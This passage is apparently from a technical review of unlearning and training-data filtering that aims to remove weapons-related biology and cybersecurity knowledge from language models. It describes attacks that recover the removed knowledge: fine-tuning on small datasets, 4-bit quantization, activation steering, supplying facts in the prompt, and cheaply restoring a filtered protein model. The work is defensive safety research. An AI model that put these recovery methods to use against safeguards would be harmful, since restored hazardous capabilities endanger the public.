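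1. Unlearn A while training the model to keep B. The resulting inhibitor has to affect A alone.
2. Unlearn A and B together. This may add an inhibitor that covers both.

Retraining on B should then remove the shared inhibitor but leave A's own in place, while retraining on A should remove both. The prediction held in a small classifier of points on a plane. Retraining on B raised accuracy on A to 93% after standard unlearning, but only to 30% after layered unlearning. Retraining on A still restored B almost completely. A layered version of RMU produced the same one-way barrier in Zephyr-7B.

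This is good evidence that a shared mechanism causes much of the recovery, because the researchers predicted which facts would return. But the barrier was weaker when they retrained on raw text instead of multiple-choice questions, so part of it was apparently specific to the multiple-choice format. Raw text raised recovery by 5% on average for ordinary RMU and by 10% for layered RMU when the attacker held the groups that were unlearned later.

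Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the shared change in a model's activations. They used principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation and are common to many texts, while a long tail of minor components carries details specific to particular examples. Existing methods mostly changed the dominant ones, and retraining often reversed over 90% of those changes. Their theory gives the share of a change that retraining reverses along component k:

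R(k) ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² n)

Here σₖ² is the variance along the component, n is the number of training steps, and c is a constant. If c σₖ² n is 3 for a dominant component, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same number of steps reverses only 3%. This is close to the simplified model above, with the dominant components corresponding to b.

### Distance from the original weights

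Siddiqui and colleagues explain recovery by how far unlearning moved the weights. In their image classifiers, the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted resistance to relearning. So did linear mode connectivity, which is whether every model on the line between the two performs well. If they all do, fine-tuning can move the weights back without making the model worse along the way.

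Distance is easy to measure without running an attack, but it ignores which weights moved. Adding large random numbers to every weight would produce a great distance and a useless model. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a score that compares the change in each weight with that weight's importance:

score = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

D holds the squared change to every weight. F holds each weight's importance for the forget set relative to the retain set, and R holds the reverse. The score is high when unlearning mainly changed the weights that matter for the forget set. Across 30 unlearned language models, the score's correlation with the amount of recovered knowledge was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. Without the models made with the paper's own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

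The size of a training update to a weight is proportional to the weight's input activation. If retain data produces no activation at that weight, fine-tuning on that data can't change it, and whatever change unlearning made survives. The argument is weaker when the attacker also has some of the forget data, because that data activates the same weights again. Chen and colleagues also note that the score mostly separates selective changes from diffuse ones. It is much worse at ranking the diffuse methods, which include gradient ascent, NPO and RMU.

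Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, raise a more basic problem for any measure of this kind. Attention multiplies one set of numbers, called queries, by another set, called keys. If someone multiplies all the query weights by 8 and divides all the key weights by 8, every product stays the same, and so does the model's output. But the weights have changed a lot, and fine-tuning proceeds at a different speed. An ordinary model that had learned dangerous biology in pretraining needed 125 training steps to reach 60% accuracy on the attacker's training questions. After one such rescaling, which removed no knowledge, it needed 225.

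Slow relearning is therefore not enough to show that information is gone. Rosati and colleagues also construct a model that contains no information about the answers yet learns them in one step, so fast relearning doesn't show that information remained. They use the same rescaling to dispute how well filtered models resist fine-tuning. The objection to relying on relearning speed applies less to Deeb and Roger's test, which measures whether facts outside the training set return, not how quickly the model learns the facts inside it.

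### Recovery through compression

Compressing a model can also undo unlearning that changed the weights only slightly, even without further training. Developers often compress a model before using it by storing each weight with fewer bits, a step called quantization. Going from the usual 16 bits to 4 leaves only 16 possible values for each weight within a block, so every weight moves to the nearest one. If unlearning changed a weight too little, the old and new values round to the same number.

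*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the gap between neighboring values a compressed weight can take as the largest weight divided by 2ᴺ⁻¹, where N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8 and unlearning changed another weight from 0.32 to 0.33. With 4 bits, the gap is 0.8 / 8, or 0.1, and both numbers round to 0.3. With 8 bits, the gap is 0.8 / 128, or 0.00625, and the two numbers round to different values. This is why 4-bit compression can undo unlearning while 8-bit compression mostly does not.

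How much unlearned text returns after compression depends heavily on the unlearning method. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) applied 4-bit compression to models that had unlearned text from MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books. On one measure of how much of the text a model still reproduces, scores rose from 0 to 71.3 for SimNPO and from 0 to 49.2 for NPO with a penalty for changing other knowledge. The original model scored 94.0 after the same compression. The score stayed at 0 for gradient ascent and fell slightly for RMU.

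The effect has been smaller on WMDP. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, cite earlier work in which compression recovered up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge. In their own tests, gradient ascent reduced Llama-3.1-8B's biology score from 76.3% to 26.0%, and compression raised it only to 31.0%. The largest rise was for SimNPO on Qwen-3-8B, where compression raised the cybersecurity score from 27.0% to 40.3%, about halfway back to the original 53.7%.

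These figures don't fit the simplest rounding explanation, that compression erases every small change. Sadhu and colleagues estimate that unlearning typically changes a weight by about a millionth, several hundred times less than the gap between neighboring values, so under that explanation the compressed model would have scored close to the original's 76.3%. But a weight near a rounding boundary can cross it after a tiny change, and then it moves by a whole gap. With billions of weights, enough of these crossings can preserve much of the unlearning. *DurableUn* (2026) found that models' behavior also depended on whether the developer merged the unlearning changes into the main weights before compressing them.

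A method that survives compression can still fail under retraining, as RMU did. Compression is a useful test because people routinely compress models and can restore the removed knowledge by accident, but a determined attacker has more effective options.

### Making unlearning resist fine-tuning

Several recent methods try to make relearning harder by changing how or where unlearning acts. The explanations above suggest different targets.

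Siddiqui and colleagues use the link between distance and resistance in a family of weight-space regularization methods, which push the unlearned weights away from the original ones during unlearning. They report the best resistance of any method at the time, but their results are for image classifiers, and the attack they describe in most detail is fine-tuning on the retain set. No result of this kind shows that distance protects weapons knowledge in a language model from an attacker who has part of the forget set.

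Chen and colleagues instead zero out the weights that matter a lot for the forget set and little for the retain set, a method they call forget-retain pruning.

Minor Component Unlearning, from Xiao and colleagues, targets the minor components of the model's activations, because retraining does not easily reverse changes to them. It removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss, so the loss mostly affects the components that remain. It works best when combined with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), a 2025 method by Sondej and Yang that removes common directions from each weight update.

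Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, start from an account much like the inhibitor one. They argue that unlearning recruits weights that had not contributed to the dangerous answer and turns them into suppressors. For each weight θ they compute

attribution = θ × (gradient of log p with respect to θ)

where p is the probability of the dangerous answer. A positive value means that the weight supports the answer. Their method strongly limits changes to weights with zero or negative values, so that the model can't use them as new suppressors. A second constraint protects weights that matter for general knowledge. In a test on refusing harmful requests, removing the first constraint lowered the refusal rate after retraining from 88.6% to 81.2%, which supports the account for refusals at least.

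The table compares these methods on WMDP questions. Each row also gives a standard method's scores under the same attack:

| Defense | Model and subject | Data used in the attack | Accuracy before and after | Standard method, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-retain pruning | Qwen2.5-14B, cybersecurity | Retain set only | 42.9%, 41.7% | RMU: 47.9%, 55.2% |
| Minor components with CIR | Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 80% of the facts, tested on the rest | 22.8%, 26.4% | RMU: 26.7%, 49.8% |
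| Minor components with CIR | Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | 80% of the facts, tested on the rest | 25.9%, 31.6% | RMU: 28.7%, 54.6% |
| Dual-constrained erasure | Llama-3-8B, biology | 20% of the forget set | 31.9%, 32.5% | Gradient ascent: 37.6%, 52.4% |

The biology result for minor components is the most impressive. After retraining on 80% of the facts, the model answered the remaining questions about as well as someone guessing, and its MMLU score had fallen by less than one point. The knowledge tested came from pretraining, and Deeb and Roger had found recovery rates of at least 88% in this kind of test. This progress is a reason not to treat their 2024 result as a permanent limit on unlearning.

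Much of the resistance to these attacks comes from CIR, however. Adding the minor-component step to RMU alone barely changed accuracy after the cybersecurity attack (53.9%, compared with 54.6% without it). CIR without the step, using the same forget loss as in the table, held biology accuracy to 29.7% after the attack. Adding the step to CIR made more difference for cybersecurity, where it lowered accuracy after the attack from 37.2% to 31.6%.

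Dual-constrained erasure also builds on CIR and uses CIR's forget loss for these questions. After the attack, it beat CIR by 0.9 points on biology, but CIR did slightly better on cybersecurity. The attack was also light, since it trained only small matrices added to the attention layers (a technique called LoRA).

Pruning was tested against the weakest of the three WMDP attacks, since the attacker had no forget data. It also lowered the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, a large loss for a model that still answered over 40% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. Chen and colleagues used forget data in their attacks on TOFU, and pruning resisted these attacks better than the standard methods did, but the TOFU facts had been added by fine-tuning.

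Other defenses have passed similar tests. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how training updates each weight matrix. This reduced recovery for every unlearning loss tested when the attacker fine-tuned on a tenth of the forget set. *Not All Change Is Damage* reports that adding its method to RMU reduces recovery on WMDP, including when the attacker can change every weight.

Some methods are designed to make unlearning survive compression, which is a narrower problem than surviving fine-tuning. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) train the unlearned model's output scores on forgotten examples to differ from the original's by a set margin, so that the difference survives 4-bit rounding. MANSU, from Sadhu and colleagues, changes only the weights of the feed-forward layers that contribute most to the forbidden answers, and enlarges each small change until it is about as wide as the gap between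 rounded values. With MANSU, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.0% on biology before compression and 39.0% after it. Qwen-3-8B scored 61.7% and 58.1%, compared with 80.3% for the original model. Compression didn't undo the forgetting, but the models hadn't forgotten very much. The main experiments don't include a fine-tuning attack.

A well-funded attacker could mount a much stronger attack than any of these. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a typical test, which uses 50 documents and at most 500 training steps, and acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from every model. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned their filtered models on up to 300 million tokens. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also describe unlearning after pretraining as quick to undo and filtering as more resistant.

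Xiao and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think that even unlimited retraining would not reliably restore the minor components. But their analysis treats training as approximately linear, which becomes less realistic as the retraining gets longer.

Earlier defenses have also failed once attackers varied their methods. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a 2024 method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, against a wide range of training settings. The most effective settings restored as much accuracy as the original model reached after fine-tuning. Another 2024 defense, Tampering Attack Resistance, withstood some attacks that changed all the weights but was vulnerable to fine-tuning that trained only a small number of them.

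## Keeping knowledge out, or confining it, during training

A developer training a new model can leave the dangerous documents out, or confine what the model learns from them to weights that are easy to delete afterward. A developer with a finished model can try to move the knowledge into removable parts, or apply unlearning and then train a new network to copy only the remaining behavior. Most of these approaches don't require finding the scattered weights that hold the knowledge, which ordinary unlearning fails to do.

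### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter for biology text that works in two stages:

1. A language model extracts key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Any training document that contains at least two of these terms goes on to the next stage. About 92% of the documents don't, and they stay in the training data without further checks.
2. A small classifier, which the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled examples, estimates the probability that the document contains the target material. The filter removes documents that score above a threshold.

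A page about the novelist Albert Camus passes the first stage. Advice on covering a cough may contain listed terms such as "pathogens", but the classifier lets it through. Both stages flag instructions for making a pathogen.

The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model did. At this scale, the computing required isn't a serious objection to filtering.

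The researchers used the filter at two strengths. The strong version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two listed terms. This cut 8.42% of documents from the main stage of pretraining (500 billion tokens) and 9.36% from a final stage (50 billion tokens) that included more specialized text. The weak version used the classifier only in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Both versions tend to remove too much. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the classifier's recall at 98% and its precision at 44%, so it catches nearly all the target documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless.

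On fill-in-the-blank versions of the WMDP biology questions, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On multiple-choice versions they did better than chance and somewhat worse than models protected by circuit breaking, an unlearning method that turns activations away from their old direction. Scores on tests outside biology didn't noticeably fall.

Filtered models resisted attacks on their weights far better than models with circuit breaking did. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defenses. They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't rise. This is a good sign of removal, because harmless training can restore only knowledge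 that a model still has.

Altering the filtered models' activations directly was a surprisingly effective attack. It raised their scores on multiple-choice questions but not on fill-in-the-blank ones. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models a general trick for multiple-choice tests.

### Giving a filtered model the missing text

Filtering removed the dangerous facts but not the models' ability to understand them. When O'Brien and colleagues put the information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could still use it.

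Circuit breaking helps here because it responds to dangerous biology whether the facts come from the weights or the prompt. A model with both filtering and circuit breaking therefore has some protection against a user who only supplies documents and against an attacker who only fine-tunes. But none of the defenses withstood a staged attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt, probably because fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking and the prompt then supplies what the filter had kept out.

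Kyle O'Brien, who co-led the project, has since warned against relying on filtering alone. O'Brien worries that companies treat it as a robust solution, and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve. A model that reasons well can understand a technical paper with less background knowledge from its training data.

### A more selective filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to filter out documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while keeping the rest of biology and chemistry. They pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one in each pair on the filtered text and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents.

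Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge didn't fall significantly.

This effect is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found, and the choice of filter may explain much of the difference. Their keyword list came from WMDP's forget set, so it closely matched the test. The Anthropic filter targeted documents that were themselves harmful, and the researchers set its threshold to protect natural science. WMDP's questions cover material that is only close to harmful knowledge, much of which a selective filter would leave in. The benchmark could therefore understate how much the Anthropic filter reduced truly dangerous knowledge. The unfiltered model also scored low, which left only 8.7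 points to remove.

The study also shows how hard it is to choose a classifier. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds on documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the researchers tried it as a second check on documents that the small model had flagged. The resulting filter slightly raised WMDP accuracy instead of reducing it. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. They left the effect of fine-tuning to future work, so the study doesn't measure tamper resistance.

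Outsiders know little about how companies use filtering. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), describes filtering the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that the large companies reveal almost nothing about this part of their work.

### Restoring a filtered protein model for 80 dollars

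*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) seems to contradict the finding that the effects of filtering withstand fine-tuning. The models in this study were trained on protein sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models learn to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Biologists use them to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein, and those estimates could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

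The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, each on about 315 billion tokens. They filtered the data at several levels. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models because they benefit more from viral data. One test compared the models' predictions with laboratory measurements of mutations. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were removed from the training data. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

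Results for individual viruses differed widely from the average. In the largest filtered model, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the lost ability to predict viral proteins. Mutation prediction showed almost no loss for the family that includes influenza. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the variation could be chance.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral families that the filter had removed. This restored nearly all the lost performance at every size. The largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, which cost between 47 and 79 dollars. The cost rose with model size, so it may become an obstacle for models much larger than these.

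### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies disagree mainly about what counts as resistance. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with other defenses, most of which fail within several hundred steps. Maiwald and colleagues asked what recovery would cost, and estimate that undoing the filter in O'Brien's models would also cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset were available. Ten thousand steps is a long attack for unlearning research, but almost anyone who knows how to fine-tune a model could run it.

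The attackers also had different data. Most protein sequences are in public databases, already labeled by virus, and the researchers fine-tuned on the same families they had filtered out. An attacker who wants to teach a language model about weapons has to find the right documents, judge which are reliable and put together a training set. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made training set, which was also small compared with what their filter had removed. If the documents removed from the main stage of pretraining were of average length, they contained about 42 billion tokens (8.42% of 500 billion), over a hundred times as many as the attack used.

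Fine-tuning on viral proteins teaches a model about them whether or not it has seen any before, so neither result suggests that the filtered models had kept hidden knowledge of viruses. Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned their largest models on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. The filtered model's correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, but the unfiltered model also improved and stayed 0.091 ahead. The filtered model presumably became better at predicting mutations in general without recovering what it had missed about viruses.

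Filtering is therefore a good answer to the claim that complete removal is impractical, at least for a new model and a subject that a classifier can recognize. It is less effective against misuse, because even after complete removal, an attacker who has the missing data can teach it to the model. It still protects against people who would have relied on the model for that information. Maiwald and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for biology and suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data as well as to the models.

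### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with a good use for it. A vaccine laboratory might want the virology that a public chatbot should lack, and with filtering the developer would have to train a second model. Confinement can produce both models from one training run. The developer trains the model on all the data but directs what it learns from harmful text into a small set of chosen weights. The developer can then keep those weights for the laboratory and delete them for everyone else.

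The basic technique is gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. The gradient is the signal that determines how training changes each weight. Gradient routing blocks part of it depending on the subject of the text, so that harmful documents mainly change weights the developer has chosen. The developer then has the kind of list of weights that OracleGrad needed in the LACUNA experiment with planted facts.

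Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It sets aside a few attention heads and feed-forward units in every layer and applies these rules:

| Label of the text | How the model reads it | Weights that training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | With all its weights | Only the removable ones |
| Harmless | With the removable weights set to zero | Only the others |
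| Unlabeled | With all its weights | All of them |

After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero. The rule for harmless text prepares the model for this step by forcing the other weights to work without the removable ones.

The original technique blocked gradients as they passed back through the activations. That also distorted the signal to earlier layers, and it still let harmful text change some weights outside the chosen set. SGTM computes the full gradient first, and then discards the part that belongs to weights the text isn't allowed to change:

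update from harmful text = (gradient for removable weights, 0 for all others)

Shilov and colleagues used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights that they trained on English Wikipedia. The removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. For any given level of general knowledge, the model predicted biology text less well than models trained on filtered data. It also learned general subjects slightly more slowly, as if it had been trained with about 5% less compute.

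They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained without any safeguard:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

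Under fine-tuning, the SGTM model took seven times as long as the RMU model to recover the targeted knowledge, and about as long as the model trained with the stricter filter. It took slightly longer than the model trained with the weaker filter, partly because it was a slightly worse model overall. When the researchers compared it with a filtered model that was equally good at general subjects, the two recovered the knowledge at about the same rate in the later stages of fine-tuning.

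The SGTM and filtered models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so the experiment measured only how well they predicted text. Biology also makes up a much larger share of Wikipedia than weapons knowledge does of a normal training set.

### A separate module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use the same idea to create several removable subjects at once. Their design, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small modules to each feed-forward layer, one per subject. The layer's output is

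h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the core, which is always on, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if off. With four modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, the developer can offer 16 combinations (2⁴) from one model. A hospital might get the virology module, and a network security company the cybersecurity module.

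When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module are both on. Training always updates the module, and it updates the core with a probability that the developer chooses. In the main experiment this probability was 0.5, so the core learned from about half of the virology batches. Raising the probability improves performance when the module is on but makes the separation less clean. On general text, one module chosen at random is sometimes on as well, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

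Roland and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a subject by its compute ratio. They find the point in training at which an ordinary model predicted text on that subject equally well, and divide the computing used up to that point by the total. A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as the fully trained ordinary one, and 0.6 means it matches the ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The ratio doesn't fall to zero for a subject absent from a model's training data, because general knowledge of English helps it predict any text. In an experiment with children's stories, a model trained without any stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them.

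In models with 800 million weights, GRAM's results were close to those of separate filtered models, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. Filtering took five times as much computing because it needed a new model for each of the five combinations tested. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from the removed subjects to try to recover the removed knowledge. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, but an unlearning method that makes the model's predictions on harmful text as uncertain as possible lost most of its effect. The researchers describe this as a limited attack and expect a larger one to recover more knowledge, even from filtered models.

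They also trained models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As in the protein study, filtering removed more of the target knowledge in larger models, and so did GRAM. They suggest that most of what a small model learns from virology papers is ordinary English, which it can learn from other text, while a larger model learns more virology. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

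A simpler alternative did almost as well as GRAM. The developer trains the core on general text, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each subject. The add-ons matched GRAM when used one at a time. But unlike GRAM's modules, which could be combined freely, they interfered with one another when the researchers switched on several together.

None of this has reached a commercial product. Anthropic, which supported the GRAM research, has not used the method in any Claude model or tested it at the scale of its largest ones. Roland and colleagues don't know how the separation would hold up when a developer trains the model to follow instructions. Both warn that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. With confinement, developers don't have to find where the knowledge is stored, because they choose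 where it goes, but they still have to decide what counts as virology and what counts as ordinary biology.

### When harmful documents have no label

Every method that sorts training text will miss some harmful documents, and a model trained on filtered data learns from the missed ones as usual. This may matter more for larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of poisoned documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If missed documents work the same way, a larger model trained on more text will need a more accurate filter.

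Confinement handles missed documents better. Shilov and colleagues tested this on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabeled, so that training on them could change any weight. When 20% of the Spanish was unlabeled, the model read 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the removable weights, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000. They call the ratio leakage:

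leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, since the model learns fully from whatever the filter misses. With SGTM, leakage stayed at or below 2% in the largest model tested, even when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

A process called absorption explains this. Once the removable weights have learned Spanish from labeled stories, they become active whenever Spanish appears, so they also receive most of the changes from unlabeled Spanish stories. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly unlabeled text would change each group of weights. Spanish text would mainly change the removable weights, and English text would mainly change the rest.

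Absorption may also explain why SGTM did better than filtering on Wikipedia data. A biography of a doctor or an article about a river can contain some biology without being labeled as biology. A filter keeps or drops the whole article, while SGTM can send some of the biology to the removable weights and keep the rest of the article.

GRAM has the same advantage on more realistic subjects. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of all training data. Training on unlabeled text used and updated the core and every module. The compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the add-ons. Filtering is the standard for judging other methods when all the labels are right, but it was clearly worse than GRAM when half were missing.

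These tests removed labels at random, but a real classifier would tend to miss unusual documents, such as a laboratory protocol in a forum post full of slang. The removable weights may not respond to documents so different from the labeled ones, and absorption would then help less. The Wikipedia experiment is the best evidence against this worry because its labels came from a real classifier, but the model was small and biology is an easy subject to recognize.

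### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Gradient routing and its successors have to start at the beginning of pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) adapts the idea to existing models with a method called REX. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token, for example 8 out of 256.

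REX has four steps:

1. In every layer, find the eight experts that the router picks more often for harmful text than for general text. Add a copy of each to the model, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Harmful text can change only the new experts. General text runs without them and can change only the old ones. The router also learns to send harmful text to the new experts and to keep general text away from them.
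3. Delete the new experts.
4. Apply a light version of RMU to suppress what is left.

On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights, the biology results were:

| Treatment | WMDP biology | WMDP biology after harmless fine-tuning | MMLU after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| Light RMU only | 41.6% | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| Deleting the new experts only | 62.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
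| Full REX, fine-tuned after deletion | 32.4% | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Full REX, fine-tuned before the final deletion | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.7% |

The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material taken out.

Jin and colleagues emphasize the 42.8%. To get this figure, they put the new experts back after step 4, fine-tuned the whole model, and deleted the experts again. Anything the model relearned about biology went mostly into the experts, and disappeared with them. That is useful for a developer who wants to train a model further before releasing it. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the deleted experts, so the 63.0% is the better guide to what would happen next. On that figure, harmless fine-tuning brought back about 60% of what REX had removed:

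(63.0 − 32.4) / (83.2 − 32.4) = 30.6 / 50.8 ≈ 0.60

Light RMU alone did even worse, returning almost to the original model's score. REX therefore improves on ordinary unlearning but is far less resistant than filtered models, whose scores didn't rise at all after harmless fine-tuning. The main experiments also don't include an attack with harmful data.

Judging by the 62.9%, this is probably because deleting the new experts removed only about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Jin and colleagues explain that some knowledge stays in the old experts, and some is in attention and other shared parts that REX doesn't change. RMU has to hide this remaining knowledge. The result fits the argument for partial removal, because even a method that rebuilds part of a model's structure leaves much of the knowledge behind once the model has learned biology in the ordinary way.

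The new experts did hold specific knowledge, though. In another model, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts left it at about 79%. The results were also better for cybersecurity, where the Qwen model scored 28.2% after REX and 35.9% after someone fine-tuned the released version.

The main experiments don't test how well REX works with mislabeled data. Its general text comes from a large collection of educational web pages, which presumably includes some biology. Training on those pages would make the old experts retain that biology.

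### Training a fresh network on a suppressed model's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. At each position in a text, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can behave as if it had never learned something and still contain the knowledge. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only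 model learned it.

They repeated the matching with a student that started from random weights, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Both students had learned to produce the same outputs, but only one had started with weights that contained Korean. Yoon, Jun and No propose that an unlearned model should behave like one retrained without the forget set. A method could therefore meet that standard without removing the knowledge.

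The fresh student has no hidden knowledge to inherit because it never receives the teacher's weights. In the notation of Deeb and Roger's test, if S is the student's weights after training and D is everything it trained on, then

I(S, Y) ≤ I(D, Y)

The student can't contain more information about the answer Y than its training material does, and that material consists of the teacher's outputs and the texts that produced them. Suppose a teacher has unlearned that the invented Kelder virus enters cells through the receptor LR4. If its outputs don't favor LR4 over any other receptor, the student won't learn from them to favor it. The fact may still be in the teacher's weights, but the student isn't trained on those.

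The protection depends on how little the teacher's predictions reveal about the fact. If the teacher gives LR4 a probability of 0.1% and every other receptor 0.01%, it will almost never name LR4 in conversation, but the student can still learn which receptor stands out. Lee and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. RMU left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the problems it was meant to forget, compared with 1.3% for a method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible. The student of the RMU teacher was also easier to retrain.

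Training a student from scratch costs about as much as pretraining, so Lee and colleagues looked for a cheaper version. Their method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise of the kind developers use to set a new model's starting weights, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 none of the old weights remain. For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 become 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2, or 0.212. The undamaged unlearned model then serves as the teacher, and training stops when the student reaches at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the knowledge to keep, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

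More damage made the models more resistant to retraining, but repairing them took more computing. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with the computing used. For arithmetic, it improved meaningfully only with heavy damage (α of at least 0.55). At the strongest settings, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% as much computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

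The saving in labels matters less than it seems, because O'Brien and colleagues labeled a whole training set automatically with less than 1% of the compute used for training. Saving 20 to 40% of pretraining compute is also modest for a method meant to avoid retraining. UNDO makes most sense for a developer who already plans to distill the model, since unlearning beforehand adds little compute.

The evidence on weapons knowledge is also weaker. Lee and colleagues tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion weights, using light damage (α = 0.25) and no noise. It made both RMU and the uncertainty method harder to reverse on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. But it lowered MMLU scores by 4.88 points on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. The researchers attribute this to the short repair stage, which used text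 equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. A company with the full training data could repair the model for longer, but Lee and colleagues have demonstrated this only on models with 100 million weights.

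## Partial removal as a target, and how to measure it

Nobody has yet completely removed weapons knowledge from a large, fully trained model, so developers of such models can only aim for partial removal. This can mean that the model contains less of the knowledge, that recovering the knowledge takes more effort, or that the developer removed only the most dangerous details. Each goal needs its own measure, because a method can achieve one and fail at another.

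### Less knowledge left

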